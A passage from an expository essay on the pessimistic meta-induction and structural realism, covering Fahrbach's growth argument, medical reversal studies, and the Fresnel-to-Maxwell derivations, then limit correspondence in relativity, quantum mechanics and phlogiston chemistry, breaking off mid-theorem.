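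A newer and larger count has a similar weakness. *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* reports that scientists have abandoned only 1% of more than 750 major discoveries, including theoretical ones. But a list of discoveries is likely to leave out most of the theories that pessimists have in mind, because people don't usually call rejected theories, such as the phlogiston theory, discoveries.

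Nobody who has tried to count has found a ratio close to Laudan's. But the counts are too biased towards current science to support a confident forecast that current theories will survive.

### The growth of science

Fahrbach thinks pessimists have been looking at the wrong period. The number of journal articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 20 years for about three centuries, and the number of scientists has grown at roughly the same rate. When output doubles every 20 years, about half of the total falls within the last 20 years, three quarters within the last 40, and seven eighths within the last 60. Fahrbach estimates, a little more cautiously, that at least 80% of all scientific work has taken place since 1950, and at least 95% since 1915. Probably 80 to 90% of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive today, compared with only about 7% of all people.

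Derek de Solla Price, a pioneer in the statistical study of science, put the doubling time at 10 to 15 years. He expected the growth to level off eventually, but *The Scientization of Science 1900–2020* (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2025) calls that prediction incorrect.

Scientists gave up every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, during what was, by Fahrbach's figures, the first 5% of all scientific work. He argues that the best theories have been entirely stable since then. His examples include evolution by natural selection, the periodic table, and the theory that bacteria and viruses cause infectious diseases. He thinks work is a better measure than years because a theory could fail each time scientists apply it. Chemists weakly test the periodic table whenever they run a reaction, since a reaction that created or destroyed an element would count against it.

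Fahrbach also uses the pessimist's own method to argue against pessimism. Theories of light changed at least four times between 1600 and 1915, while scientists in all fields published about 3 million articles. That is more than one revolution per million articles. Scientists now publish more than 6 million articles a year, so at the old rate there should be a revolution every other month, which is plainly not happening.

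K. Brad Wray objects that earlier scientists could have argued in the same way. In *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science* (2018), he describes this kind of realism as a tacit appeal to epistemic privilege, in which the realist grants that people were wrong to trust the successful theories of the past but makes an exception for our own. A physicist in 1890 who knew Fahrbach's growth rate could have worked out that about seven eighths of all scientific work had taken place since 1830. Physicists had believed for most of those sixty years that light was a wave in an ether, so by Fahrbach's reasoning she should have concluded that the ether theory was safe from being overturned.

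Fahrbach could answer that the total amount of testing is what counts. At a doubling time of 20 years, scientists by 1890 had done less than 2% of the work they would have done by 2010. This is a fair answer, but the percentages don't tell us how severely scientists have tested a particular theory, or whether theories stop failing after some amount of testing. Nobody has shown that they do. A theory can also pass many tests that are all much alike. Astronomers and engineers relied on Newton's mechanics for two centuries, nearly always at speeds where its errors were too small to notice.

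Fahrbach acknowledges that he is assuming a link between the amount of scientific work and the success of the best theories, and that he still needs a better account of what makes a theory "most successful". Without one, he risks picking out theories that have survived and then treating their survival as remarkable. Some of his examples are about things that people could in principle observe, such as ice ages, and van Fraassen would not object to those. Fahrbach also leaves fundamental physics off his list because he thinks it has special problems.

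### One field at a time

Everyone discussed so far has treated science as a single population. Samuel Ruhmkorff suggests that if pessimistic inductions have a future, it is as local inductions, which use one field's record to draw a conclusion about that field alone. Base rates are easier to find at this scale, and in a laboratory one can often measure them directly. Physicists looking for the W particle, for instance, used independently tested theories to work out how often other collisions would imitate it.

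Medicine is a good place to try a local induction, because doctors keep testing one another's claims. In 2002 the French liver specialist Thierry Poynard and his colleagues examined 474 conclusions about cirrhosis and hepatitis in adults, from articles published between 1945 and 1999. They judged that 60% were still true in 2000, 19% were obsolete and 21% were false. Newton-Smith's figure of 200 years was a guess, but Poynard's team used their data to estimate a half-life of 45 years, after which only about half of a batch of conclusions would still count as true.

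John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist, published a less favorable count in 2005. He examined 49 of the most cited clinical studies of the previous fifteen years, 45 of which had reported that a treatment worked. Later studies contradicted 7 of those 45, found a weaker effect in another 7, and supported 20. The remaining 11 had gone largely unchallenged. Of the other 34 claims, 14 (41%) were wrong or exaggerated.

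The oncologist Vinay Prasad and his colleagues published a newer count in 2013, drawn from ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found 363 articles that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of them, or 40%, the practice was found to be no better than what doctors had done before or a simpler alternative. Another 138 confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive. In 2019 a group that included Prasad reported 396 such reversals among more than 3,000 trials in three leading journals. That is about 13%, but most of those trials did not test established practices, so the two percentages do not conflict.

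The 40% figure is probably higher than the failure rate among all established practices, because researchers are more likely to run an expensive trial of a practice they already doubt. Still, the figure is useful to a doctor in a way that Laudan's ratio is not, because it applies to a definite group of claims and gives her a reason to hesitate over a treatment that has become routine without a good trial.

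It gives her no reason to doubt that viruses cause hepatitis. These studies are mostly about whether treatments and tests work, and a conclusion can become obsolete simply because a better drug comes along. Ruhmkorff himself thinks local inductions will not lead to general distrust of science.

Roush's objection, that new methods make old failures a poor guide, ought to apply here too, since randomized trials were rare in 1945 and are now routine. But Poynard and his colleagues found no sign that better methods made conclusions last longer. After 20 years, 85% of the conclusions from randomized trials were still accepted, compared with 87% of those from non-randomized studies. The evidence comes from a single branch of medicine and measures only how long people accepted a conclusion. Better methods might also have exposed errors sooner.

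A local induction looks most threatening in fundamental physics. A referee suggested to Magnus and Callender that the pessimist should consider only fundamental theories, since we know that all of them except the present ones are false. They answered that it is hard to say which theories are fundamental. Thermodynamics might have qualified when physicists thought of heat as a fluid, but it clearly does not today, and quantum field theory may not qualify even now. This uncertainty makes it hard to count the failures in the historical record, but it doesn't make the record much more encouraging.

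Realists dispute the pessimist's conclusion little when it comes to fundamental physics. Fahrbach sets the field aside. Worrall says that no one should believe quantum mechanics will survive entirely intact, however stunning its success, because its basic postulates do not fit together and it does not fit with general relativity. A realist like Worrall can therefore agree with the pessimist that the field's present theories are not strictly true, but disagree about how much of them later physicists will keep.

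## From Fresnel's ether to Maxwell's field: the case for structural realism

Worrall expects later physicists to keep the structure of present theories. The argument he gave for this in 1989 goes roughly like this:

1. Fresnel's theory of light correctly predicted things he had not built it to fit, such as the bright spot in the shadow of a disc. It would be an incredible coincidence if he had got nothing right about what lies behind the appearances.
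2. He was wrong about what light is, because no elastic solid fills space.
3. Maxwell's theory kept Fresnel's equations, and kept more of his theory than a record of what people had observed.
4. So Fresnel's success came from the relations that his equations describe, and he was right about those.
5. Our own best theories succeed in the same way, and physicists may one day replace them in the same way. We should therefore believe what they imply about relations, but not what they imply about the nature of the things related.

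Anyone can check that the equations survived by deriving them from each theory, which takes little more than school trigonometry. The derivations also show what else survived, and most of the later dispute is about that.

### Fresnel's derivation

A beam of light in air meets a flat sheet of glass at an angle i, measured from the line perpendicular to the surface. Part of the beam reflects at the same angle. The rest enters the glass and bends towards the perpendicular, to a smaller angle r. Snell's law, which was old by Fresnel's time, relates the two angles: sin i = n sin r. The refractive index n is the factor by which light is slower in glass than in air, about 1.5 for ordinary glass.

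Fresnel wanted to know how much light glass reflects and how much it lets through. He assumed that the ether consisted of molecules with mass, and that light was a wave in which these molecules swing at right angles to the beam. If the incoming and reflected beams are drawn on a sheet of paper standing upright on the glass, the molecules can swing crosswise (straight through the paper and parallel to the glass) or in-plane (within the paper). Light is polarized if it vibrates in only one of these directions.

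He also assumed that the molecules' top speed is proportional to the light's amplitude, and that the brightness is proportional to the amplitude squared. The ether had to be n² times as dense in glass as in air, which explains why light travels more slowly there. Let the incoming amplitude be 1, the reflected amplitude R and the transmitted amplitude T. Fresnel then needed two conditions.

The first is that energy is conserved. In a given time, each beam fills a volume that depends on its width and its speed, and the energy in that volume depends on the density of the ether and the square of the amplitude. The energy of the incoming beam has to equal the energy of the other two together, which works out as

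(1 − R²) cos i = n T² cos r

The other condition is that the ether does not slip at the surface. Molecules just above the glass and just below it must move along the surface at the same speed. Above the glass, the incoming and reflected motions add up, so for crosswise vibration

1 + R = T

Since 1 − R² is (1 − R)(1 + R), one can replace T with 1 + R in the energy equation and cancel a factor to get

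R = (cos i − n cos r) / (cos i + n cos r)

By Snell's law, this is equivalent to Fresnel's formula, R = −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r). When the vibration is in the plane of incidence, only part of the motion is along the surface, so the no-slip condition becomes (1 + R) cos i = T cos r. The same steps then give R = −tan(i − r) / tan(i + r).

This reasoning has a gap. In-plane vibration also moves the ether into and out of the glass, and Fresnel did not require that motion to match on the two sides. In a real solid it would have to match, or the material would tear or overlap. Saatsi (2005), in *Re-thinking Scientific Realism*, calls this unequal treatment a notorious weakness of the argument.

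### The same equations from Maxwell's theory

In Maxwell's theory, light is an electric field and a magnetic field that vibrate at right angles to each other and to the beam. Predicting what happens at the glass requires a rule relating the fields on the two sides of its surface.

According to Faraday's law, the electric field added up around the edge of a rectangle depends on how fast the magnetic field passing through the rectangle is changing. Suppose the rectangle is upright, with one long side just above the surface of the glass and the other just below it. As the long sides move closer together, the rectangle's area shrinks to nothing, and so does the magnetic field passing through it. The contributions of the two long sides must then cancel, so the electric field along the surface is the same in the glass as in the air. A companion law gives the same rule for the magnetic field, provided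 that the glass is not magnetic and no current runs along its surface.

In glass, the magnetic field of a light wave is n times as strong, relative to the electric field, as it is in air. If the electric field vibrates crosswise, the magnetic field vibrates in-plane, and the reflected beam's magnetic field along the surface points the opposite way. The two rules then give

1 + R = T

(1 − R) cos i = n T cos r

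The equation for the electric field is Fresnel's no-slip condition, with field strength in place of the speed of molecules. Multiplying the two equations gives his energy condition, so R must be the same as before. For an in-plane electric field, the rules give (1 + R) cos i = T cos r and 1 − R = nT, which also multiply to give the energy condition. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz was the first to derive Fresnel's equations from Maxwell's theory, in his 1875 doctoral thesis.

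Maxwell's theory also closes the gap in Fresnel's reasoning. Fresnel left out the condition that the part of the vibration perpendicular to the surface must match on both sides, but he had no good reason to do so. Maxwell's theory supplies one, because the perpendicular part of the electric field does not have to match and drops by a factor of n² inside the glass.

When light passes from air into glass at 45 degrees, sin r is 0.707 divided by 1.5, or 0.471, so r is about 28.1 degrees and cos r is 0.882. The fraction of the light reflected is R².

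| Vibration | Fresnel's conditions | Maxwell's conditions | R in both | Share reflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswise | 0.707(1 − R²) = 1.323T² and 1 + R = T | 1 + R = T and 0.707(1 − R) = 1.323T | −0.303 | 9.2% |
| In-plane | 0.707(1 − R²) = 1.323T² and 0.707(1 + R) = 0.882T | 0.707(1 + R) = 0.882T and 1 − R = 1.5T | −0.092 | 0.85% |

The reflected light is mostly polarized perpendicular to the plane of incidence, so polarizing sunglasses can cut the glare from a flat surface. Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories both imply that at an angle of incidence of about 56.3 degrees, no light polarized parallel to that plane is reflected.

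The next table shows what became of the parts of Fresnel's theory.

| What happened | Parts of Fresnel's theory |
|---|---|
| Kept | The equations for R; vibration at right angles to the beam; brightness proportional to amplitude squared; the matching condition along the surface |
| Reinterpreted | The speed of ether molecules became the strength of the electric field; the energy of moving ether became the energy of the fields; the density of the ether in glass became the electrical response of the glass |
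| Dropped | The elastic solid, its molecules and the forces between them; later, any medium at all |

Wright (2017), in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*, argues that philosophers are badly wrong when they tell this story, as they often do, as if Maxwell had replaced the ether with the field. Maxwell believed in a light-carrying ether, and neither he nor his followers gave it up before 1905 in favour of a field that exists by itself. Einstein declared the ether superfluous that year, as Torretti (2007) recounts in *Getting rid of the Ether*. The correction does little harm to Worrall's argument, because Fresnel's equations lasted through two changes instead of one, first from a mechanical ether to an electromagnetic one and then to no ether.

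### How much more than the equations survived?

The survival of the equations would do little on its own to support structural realism. They relate angles to the brightness of light, and any theory that replaced Fresnel's had to get the brightness right. A constructive empiricist would expect the equations to survive even if everything Fresnel believed about unobservable things were false. Worrall therefore needs something unobservable to have survived with them. One candidate from the derivations is the no-slip condition, which concerns unobservable amplitudes at the surface and has the same form in both theories.

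Stemeroff (2022) points out that a structural realist has to rule out the possibility that physicists keep old equations only because it saves them work. Otherwise, a critic can dismiss the survival of structure as what Psillos calls "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Convenience is a poor explanation for the survival of Fresnel's equations, because Maxwell's equations came largely from the study of electricity and magnetism, and Lorentz did not have to add Fresnel's results to them by hand.

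Still, people sometimes derive a correct equation from a false assumption. Saatsi mentions that Fresnel had earlier derived the crosswise equation by assuming that the ether vibrates lengthwise, as air does in a sound wave, and that momentum is conserved. The equation's success was therefore weak evidence for sideways vibration, although Fresnel was right about it.

Worrall credits Poincaré with the idea that structure survives, but Poincaré may have had a different reason for expecting it. Massimi (2010), in *Structural Realism: a neo-Kantian perspective*, says Poincaré thought Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories were continuous because both rest on the conservation of energy and the principle of least action, a general rule for the paths that light and moving bodies take. He regarded such principles as useful conventions that no experiment could confirm or refute. If he was right, their survival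 is no evidence that physicists have discovered how light works, since they would have kept the principles whatever experiments showed. Laplace's particle theory of light also obeyed the principle of least action. The matching condition at the surface is better evidence, because measurements of reflected light could have shown it to be wrong.

### Psillos on structure and nature

The first of Psillos's two main objections to Worrall's argument is that equations yield no predictions until someone interprets them. Fresnel's equation R = −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r) is only a string of symbols to anyone who doesn't know that i and r are the angles of incidence and refraction and that R² is the share of the light that is reflected. If the predictions came from interpreted equations, the no-miracles argument supports the interpretation as well as the mathematics.

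Fresnel's work shows how much interpretation can matter. When light inside glass hits the surface at a large enough angle, none of it gets out, and his equations for R, the amplitude of the reflected light, then contain the square root of a negative number. Fresnel took this to mean that all the light reflects but that its vibration falls out of step by a certain amount, and experiments agreed with him. He could not have reached this conclusion from the mathematics alone, because he needed to think of R as describing a wave.

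A structural realist can concede that the symbols need some interpretation, and Worrall certainly thought Fresnel was right about more than the symbols themselves. But the structural realist then has to explain how much interpretation he accepts, and why it doesn't include an account of what light is.

Psillos also objects that nobody can draw a line between a thing's nature and its structure. To describe the nature of a thing, he thinks, is to describe its properties and the laws it obeys. A physicist explaining what an electric field is will probably start with how it pushes charges and changes over time. If this kind of description tells us about a thing's nature, then Fresnel knew something about the nature of light, such as that its vibrations are at right angles to the beam. It is hard to see what else its nature could be, or why a scientist should care about it. So Psillos thinks Fresnel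 was right about some basic properties of light and wrong about others, which is an ordinary realist verdict.

He is probably right that there is in general no sharp line between structure and nature, but Worrall may not need one. "The vibrating thing is made of molecules" is clearly a different kind of claim from "its amplitude along the surface is the same on both sides", and in this case the first kind turned out to be false.

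A later ether theory shows even more clearly that a theory can have the right law and be wrong about what obeys it. In the 1830s the Irish mathematician James MacCullagh stopped trying to build a mechanical model of the ether and looked for a general law of its motion instead. According to *James MacCullagh's ether* (2010), this led him to the structure that optics later shared with Maxwell's electrodynamics. Saatsi adds that no elastic solid, the kind of ether MacCullagh was looking for, could obey his law, whereas Maxwell's field obeys it exactly, as George FitzGerald showed in 1878.

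### Saatsi's reanalysis

Saatsi agrees with Worrall that Fresnel's theory contained a truth that explains its success, but thinks Worrall is unclear about what that truth was. Saatsi finds two different ideas in *How to Remain (Reasonably) Optimistic*, the 1994 reply to Laudan in which Worrall returned to the ether. In some passages, what survives is formal: disturbances in Maxwell's field obey laws mathematically identical to Fresnel's. In others, Worrall credits Fresnel with the correct belief that something oscillates at right angles to the beam and that what we see depends on it, even though Fresnel was completely mistaken about what that something is. This second idea goes well beyond mathematical form, because it is a claim about what happens in space wherever there is light.

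To find out what the success really depended on, Saatsi rebuilds the derivation of the crosswise equation with as few assumptions about light as he can:

1. A beam carries some quantity, which is proportional to the area it sweeps out, its brightness and the square of the refractive index.
2. The amount of this quantity in the incoming beam equals the amount in the reflected and refracted beams together.
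3. Polarized light also has some lopsidedness at right angles to the beam, which one can represent with an arrow. The length of the arrow squared is proportional to the brightness, and arrows for different beams add up in the usual way.
4. The part of the arrow that lies crosswise, parallel to the glass, is the same on both sides of the surface.

These assumptions are enough to derive Fresnel's equation. For Fresnel, the quantity was the energy of the moving ether and the arrow was the velocity of its molecules. In Maxwell's theory, the energy of the field and the electric field play the same roles, to a good approximation. The derivation does not require the quantity to be energy, or even anything to oscillate. Saatsi notes that nobody in Fresnel's day could convert the supposed mechanical energy of light into a better understood form and measure it, so calling the quantity energy was a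 useful guess.

Saatsi describes these as properties that very different things can share, just as water, a field and the brightness of a computer screen can all oscillate. He concludes that Fresnel's predictions were no miracle, because Fresnel had correctly described some of these properties. This explains the success about as well as Worrall's account does, but it gives us no reason to limit our beliefs to structure, since a realist could believe in the shared properties whether or not they are structural.

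Saatsi argues that this explanation's assumptions are modest but not trivial, even if they may seem weak enough for an anti-realist to accept. Light might have had no property that an arrow could represent, or the arrow might have changed abruptly at the surface.

Busch (2008), in *Eclectic realism*, objects that such properties cause nothing by themselves. Light behaves as it does because of the field, and "having a quantity that is conserved at the surface" is not a further cause, so it is unclear what these properties explain. The objection would be serious if Saatsi were trying to explain why glass reflects light. But in the thesis he mainly wants to explain why Fresnel's derivation gave the right answer, and for that it is enough that the premises it needed were true.

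A structural realist might accept Saatsi's four assumptions and call them structure. The disagreement would then be partly about a word, but the choice has consequences. Mark Newman (2006) argues in *Beyond Structural Realism* that each of the four versions he examines either collapses into empiricism, collapses into full scientific realism or becomes so abstract that it is trivial. Worrall's example shows how the first two could happen. An empiricist can accept belief in the brightness equations alone, while belief in everything the electric field does is hard to distinguish from ordinary realism. Saatsi's assumptions fall in between, which suggests that there is room for a moderate position, though not that "structure" is the best name for what it includes. The mathematician Max Newman had already raised the third problem in 1928, when he argued that a purely structural claim is true of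 any collection with enough members.

### Did "ether" refer to the field?

Laudan counted the ether theory as a failure because its central term refers to nothing. Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg denied this in 1982, suggesting that a term can refer to whatever plays the causal role that scientists had in mind when they used it. Fresnel used "ether" for whatever carries light, and since the electromagnetic field does that, he could have been referring to the field without knowing it.

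Laudan replied in *Realism without the Real* (1984) that this makes reference depend on what a theory is meant to explain instead of on how it explains it. One could then tell what a theory refers to without looking at its claims. Aristotle, who thought stones fall because they seek their natural place, could have been referring to the curvature of space-time. Successful reference would be so easy that it could no longer explain why some theories do better than others.

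Worrall replies that Fresnel's ether was supposed to be a mechanical medium, with parts that spring back when displaced, and the field has no such parts. If we say that Fresnel meant the field, we are reading our own physics back into his. Worrall thinks the most straightforward account is that Fresnel "misidentified the nature of light" but still described its structure correctly.

Psillos later defended the claim with a stricter theory of reference. In his view, each term has a core description of the properties that let the thing play its causal role, and an old term and a new one refer to the same thing only if they share that core. The ether's core description was something that stores kinetic and potential energy while light travels through it. The field fits this description, so Psillos concludes that "ether" referred to the field and that the elastic solids were only models of it.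 Requiring a shared core avoids Laudan's problem with Aristotle, since natural places and curved space-time have very little in common.

Saatsi thinks Psillos's idea that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field is far-fetched. Saatsi's version of the derivation of Fresnel's equations does not use the energy-storing role that Psillos includes among the ether's core properties, and he argues that Fresnel's notion of mechanical energy was quite different from the energy physicists now attribute to fields. He also cites Newton da Costa and Steven French, who object that Psillos's division between core properties and mere models hides how much changed with relativity. Many physicists expected the ether to provide a standard of rest for measuring the earth's motion. If "ether" simply meant the field, it is hard to understand what Einstein gave up in 1905.

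MacCullagh's theory raises a further problem for the view that a term's role fixes its reference. Fresnel thought the ether vibrates perpendicular to the plane of polarization, and MacCullagh thought it vibrates within that plane, but their theories predicted the same brightness for reflected light. In Maxwell's theory, the electric field plays the role that the ether's motion played for Fresnel, and the magnetic field plays the role it played for MacCullagh. On that view, "the motion of the ether" referred to the electric field when Fresnel used it and to the magnetic field when MacCullagh did, although each thought the other was mistaken about which way the ether moves.

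Putnam gave Bohr the benefit of the doubt about whether "electron" referred, but not the chemists who believed in phlogiston. The ether falls between these cases, and there may be no fact about which one it resembles more. Either way, Fresnel was right about the matching condition and wrong about the molecules. A realist who can explain Fresnel's success in those terms has little need to settle what "ether" referred to.

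### Worrall's later defence

Worrall later reaffirmed the position in reply to the charge that it rests on statistical fallacies. He draws on the French physicist Pierre Duhem's idea of a "natural classification", in which the relations in a theory correspond to relations among things. When a theory correctly predicts something that nobody has yet observed, we have reason to think it is such a classification. Worrall counts a field as mature once its fundamental theory has made a prediction of this kind, so he needs no separate test of maturity.

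He also refuses to limit the claim to "most" successful theories. If even a few theories had made striking predictions while being radically false, he says, calling that a miracle would no longer be persuasive. This makes his view easier to refute than one that allows exceptions. A single theory that had a success like Fresnel's but no structure that later physicists kept would seriously damage it. He ends with a section headed "structural realism lives! (So far)".

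He also thinks it is arguably reasonable to believe outright that water consists of molecules with two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. This is a large exception to his caution about natures, since it concerns what an unobservable thing is made of. His caution therefore applies mainly to fundamental theories.

Worrall has another reply to the suggestion that scientists preserve structure only for convenience. He points out that looking for theories that yield the old one as a limiting case has led physicists to theories that make successful predictions the old ones could not. This result would be odd if the practice only saved labour.

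But in a limiting case, a new theory usually yields equations that are only close to the old ones, and Worrall acknowledged in 1989 that Fresnel's equations are unusual in having survived intact. Even here, Maxwell's theory gives more general equations, which contain the magnetic properties of the two materials and reduce to Fresnel's only when these are nearly equal, as they are for air and glass. Wright argues that Fresnel's equations hold only in particular circumstances, and follows their history into nonlinear optics, which deals with light so intense that it changes how a material responds to it. In most other revolutions, the old equations turned out to be slightly wrong even in the cases they were meant for, as Newton's formula for momentum is for a moving car. A structural realist then has to explain in what sense the old theory was right about a relation that the new theory corrects.

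## How equations carry over in other revolutions, and what is lost

Unlike Fresnel's equations, most old equations reappear in a new theory only when some quantity becomes very small or very large, a relation called limit correspondence. In 1971 the philosopher of physics Heinz Post proposed as a general rule that an acceptable new theory must reduce to its predecessor in the conditions where tests had confirmed the predecessor. Hartmann (2002) explains that Post modelled the rule on a principle that Bohr and others used in the 1920s to build quantum mechanics. Worrall relies on Post's rule to extend his argument beyond Fresnel. He points out that the rule concerns only the mathematics, so a history of successful limits would support structural realism but not full scientific realism.

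### Kinetic energy

In Newtonian mechanics, a body of mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of ½mv². In special relativity its kinetic energy is

K = mc² (1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

where c is the speed of light. The two formulas look unrelated. But for any x between 0 and 1, 1/√(1 − x) equals 1 + x/2 + 3x²/8 and so on, in ever higher powers of x. Putting v²/c² in place of x, subtracting 1 and multiplying by mc² gives

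K = ½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c² + …

The Newtonian formula is the first term. The second term is ¾v²/c² times the first, so at low speeds the Newtonian value is too low by roughly that fraction. The table gives energies as multiples of mc².

| Speed | Newtonian value | Relativistic value | Error in the Newtonian value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of light speed | 0.00500 | 0.00504 | 0.75% too low |
| Half of light speed | 0.125 | 0.155 | 19% too low |
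| Nine tenths of light speed | 0.405 | 1.294 | Too low by a factor of 3.2 |
| 99% of light speed | 0.490 | 6.089 | Too low by a factor of 12 |

The earth moves round the sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and at that speed the error in the Newtonian formula is less than one part in a hundred million. A structural realist can therefore say precisely what the Newtonians got right. Their formula holds to within a certain error up to a certain speed, and anyone can calculate both figures from relativity.

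On its own, though, the reappearance of Newton's formula as the first term is weak evidence for structural realism. Any reasonably smooth formula that gives zero energy for a body at rest, and the same energy whichever way the body moves, will normally start with a multiple of v² when expanded in powers of v. Experiments on slow bodies fix the multiple at ½m. A constructive empiricist would therefore expect every acceptable successor to have Newton's formula as its first term, whatever is true of unobservable things.

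In relativity a body at rest has an energy, mc², and the philosopher Hans Radder has objected that nothing in Newtonian mechanics corresponds to this equation. Votsis (2011), in *Structural Realism: Continuity and Its Limits*, answers that Post's rule requires every successful old equation to have a counterpart in the new theory, but allows the new theory to contain equations for matters the old one never covered.

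### The symmetry algebra

In both Newtonian and relativistic physics, an experiment has the same result if someone turns the laboratory, moves it elsewhere, starts later, or sets the whole laboratory moving at a steady speed. Physicists call these operations symmetries, and the last one a boost. Such symmetries imply the conservation of energy, momentum and angular momentum, so they constrain a whole theory, whereas the formula for kinetic energy is a single result.

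The order of two operations can matter. If you give a book a quarter-turn about a vertical axis and then another about a horizontal one, it ends up facing a different way than if you had made the turns in the opposite order. A symmetry algebra records the difference that order makes for every pair of very small operations.

In special relativity, unlike in Newtonian physics, the result of two boosts at right angles depends on their order. For someone boosted to a small speed u along the x-axis, an event at position x and time t has the position x − ut and the time t − ux/c². Newtonian physics includes only the change in position. After a further boost to a small speed w along the y-axis, the event's y-position is y − w(t − ux/c²), which is y − wt + uwx/c². If the boosts come in the other order, the y-position is y − wt, and the extra term uwy/c² appears in the x-position instead. The two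 results differ by a rotation of uw/c² radians, which is a little over half a degree when both boosts are to a tenth of light speed. As c goes to infinity, the angle shrinks to zero and the order no longer matters.

| Two operations | Difference that order makes in relativity | As c goes to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Turns about two different axes | A turn about a third axis | The same |
| A turn and a boost | A boost in another direction | The same |
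| A boost to speed u and a wait of time t | A move of distance ut | The same |
| A boost to speed u and a move of distance a in the same direction | A wait of time ua/c² | None |
| Boosts to speeds u and w at right angles | A turn through uw/c² | None |

A turn and a move combine the same way in both theories, and order makes no difference for the remaining pairs in either. The right-hand column therefore describes the symmetry algebra of Newtonian physics, a structure mathematicians call a Lie algebra. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 2022 paper in which Manero argues that Lie algebras are stable when physicists change theories.

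Michael Redhead, a British philosopher of physics who favoured structural realism, was uneasy about limits like this one. He imagined a family of structures that resemble one another as some number shrinks, until the number reaches zero and the structure becomes different in kind. The symmetry algebra fits his description if the number is 1/c². For any finite c, however large, the order of two boosts matters, and a change of units turns the algebra for one value of c into the algebra for any other. The algebra becomes a different one only when c is infinite. The rule for measuring distances in space-time breaks down in the same limit. *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism* (Frigg and Votsis, 2011) reports this breakdown as Redhead's example.

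Votsis replies that a change can be partly discontinuous. A circle squashed into an oval no longer has a centre equally far from every point on its edge, but it is still a closed curve. If it is squashed further into a straight line, it is no longer a closed curve. He thinks structural realism requires only that some of the old structure's essential features survive. But someone has to decide which features are essential, and, as his own example shows, whether the structure counts as having survived can depend on that choice.

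The table shows which relations survived. One that did not was the Newtonian assumption that people in relative motion agree about which distant events happen at the same time. This was a claim about relations between events, and it was wrong. So revolutions discard structure as well as ideas about what light or matter is, and a structural realist cannot promise that every relation in a successful theory will last.

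### Quantum mechanics and gravity

Bohr expected quantum mechanics to agree with classical mechanics when Planck's constant, h, is tiny compared with the quantities involved. For example, if a pendulum takes a second to swing back and forth and carries a hundred-thousandth of a joule of energy, quantum mechanics says its energy can change only in steps of less than one part in 10²⁸, which nobody could tell from a smooth change. The formulas for energy often carry over as well, with mathematical operators replacing the numbers for position and momentum. But multiplying these operators in a different order gives a different result, and the difference is proportional to h, so it disappears in the classical limit. This was Redhead's other example, and again the lost structure matters, because classical physicists had assumed that a particle always has an exact position and an exact momentum.

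General relativity keeps Newton's equations for gravity as a limit but drops the force of gravity. In Newton's theory the sun's pull bends a planet's path, whereas in Einstein's no force acts on the planet, which follows the straightest available path through a space-time curved by the sun. Where gravity is weak and bodies move slowly, the only part of the curvature that matters much is a slight slowing of clocks near heavy bodies, which plays the role of Newton's gravitational potential, Φ. The equation for the straightest path then becomes Newton's rule that a body's acceleration is −∇Φ, the downhill slope of the potential. Einstein's equation for the curvature becomes ∇²Φ = 4πGρ, which relates the potential to the density of matter ρ and yields the inverse-square law. The corrections to Newton's equations are roughly one part in a hundred million at the earth's distance from the sun, but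 large near a neutron star.

*How theoretical terms effectively refer* (Rivat 2025) lists "gravitational force" with phlogiston and the ether as terms that appear to refer to nothing real. Yet explanations that Newton gave in terms of this force still work. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is his explanation of why we always see the same side of the moon. The earth pulls harder on the moon's near side than on its far side, so the moon stretches slightly towards us. If the moon spun faster than it orbits, its rotation would carry the bulge out of line, the earth would pull the bulge back, and friction would slow the moon's spin until it rotated once per orbit.

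Astronomers still accept this explanation and what it implies about other cases, such as that a more distant moon would have taken longer to lock. The explanation survived the loss of Newton's force because it depends only on the difference between the pull on one side of the moon and the pull on the other. In free fall the overall pull of gravity seems to vanish, as it does for an astronaut in orbit, but differences from place to place remain. Einstein kept these differences in general relativity, where they are the curvature of space-time.

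### Phlogiston

Both of those revolutions were in mathematical physics, where it is easy to say what a surviving relation is. The phlogiston theory had few equations, and Putnam denied that "phlogiston" referred to anything. But phlogiston chemists also claimed that certain processes are of the same kind and that others reverse them.

| Process | In the phlogiston theory | In modern chemistry |
|---|---|---|
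| Burning | The fuel gives off phlogiston | The fuel gives up electrons to oxygen |
| Respiration | The body gives off phlogiston | Food gives up electrons to oxygen |
| Calcination (roasting a metal to a powder) | The metal gives off phlogiston | The metal gives up electrons to oxygen |
| Smelting | The ore takes up phlogiston from charcoal | The metal in the ore takes electrons back |

Antoine Lavoisier, whose oxygen theory replaced phlogiston in the late eighteenth century, agreed that the first three processes are alike and that smelting is their opposite. Chemists could also reinterpret the old tables of affinity. In *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism* (2009), the philosopher James Ladyman concludes that the phlogiston theory correctly described some of the world's causal structure. He thinks some of its central terms may even have referred, but that realists should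 not rest their argument on this. In *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, Schurz and Votsis compare how the two theories classify things and also find a good deal of shared structure.

Gerhard Schurz has tried to prove that such agreement is no accident. Schurz, in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*, sets out a theorem about an old theory T and a successor T*, each of them consistent. It rests on four assumptions:

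1. T and T* share a vocabulary for describing results without using either theory, and they apply to the same set of circumstances, which divides into at least two kinds.
2. From what happens to a thing in one kind of circumstance, T lets one predict what will happen to it in another. These predictions come from a single theoretical description, φ, and in each kind of circumstance some observable result shows whether φ is true of the thing.
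3. T* yields the same predictions, and does so by way of its own theoretical description of the thing.
4. From a purely theoretical description of a thing, neither theory lets one deduce which circumstances it will be in. A metal's inner nature, for example, does not settle whether anyone will drop it in acid.

It follows that T* contains a description φ* that is true of a thing in those circumstances exactly when φ is:

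in circumstances A, φ(x) if and only if φ*(x)

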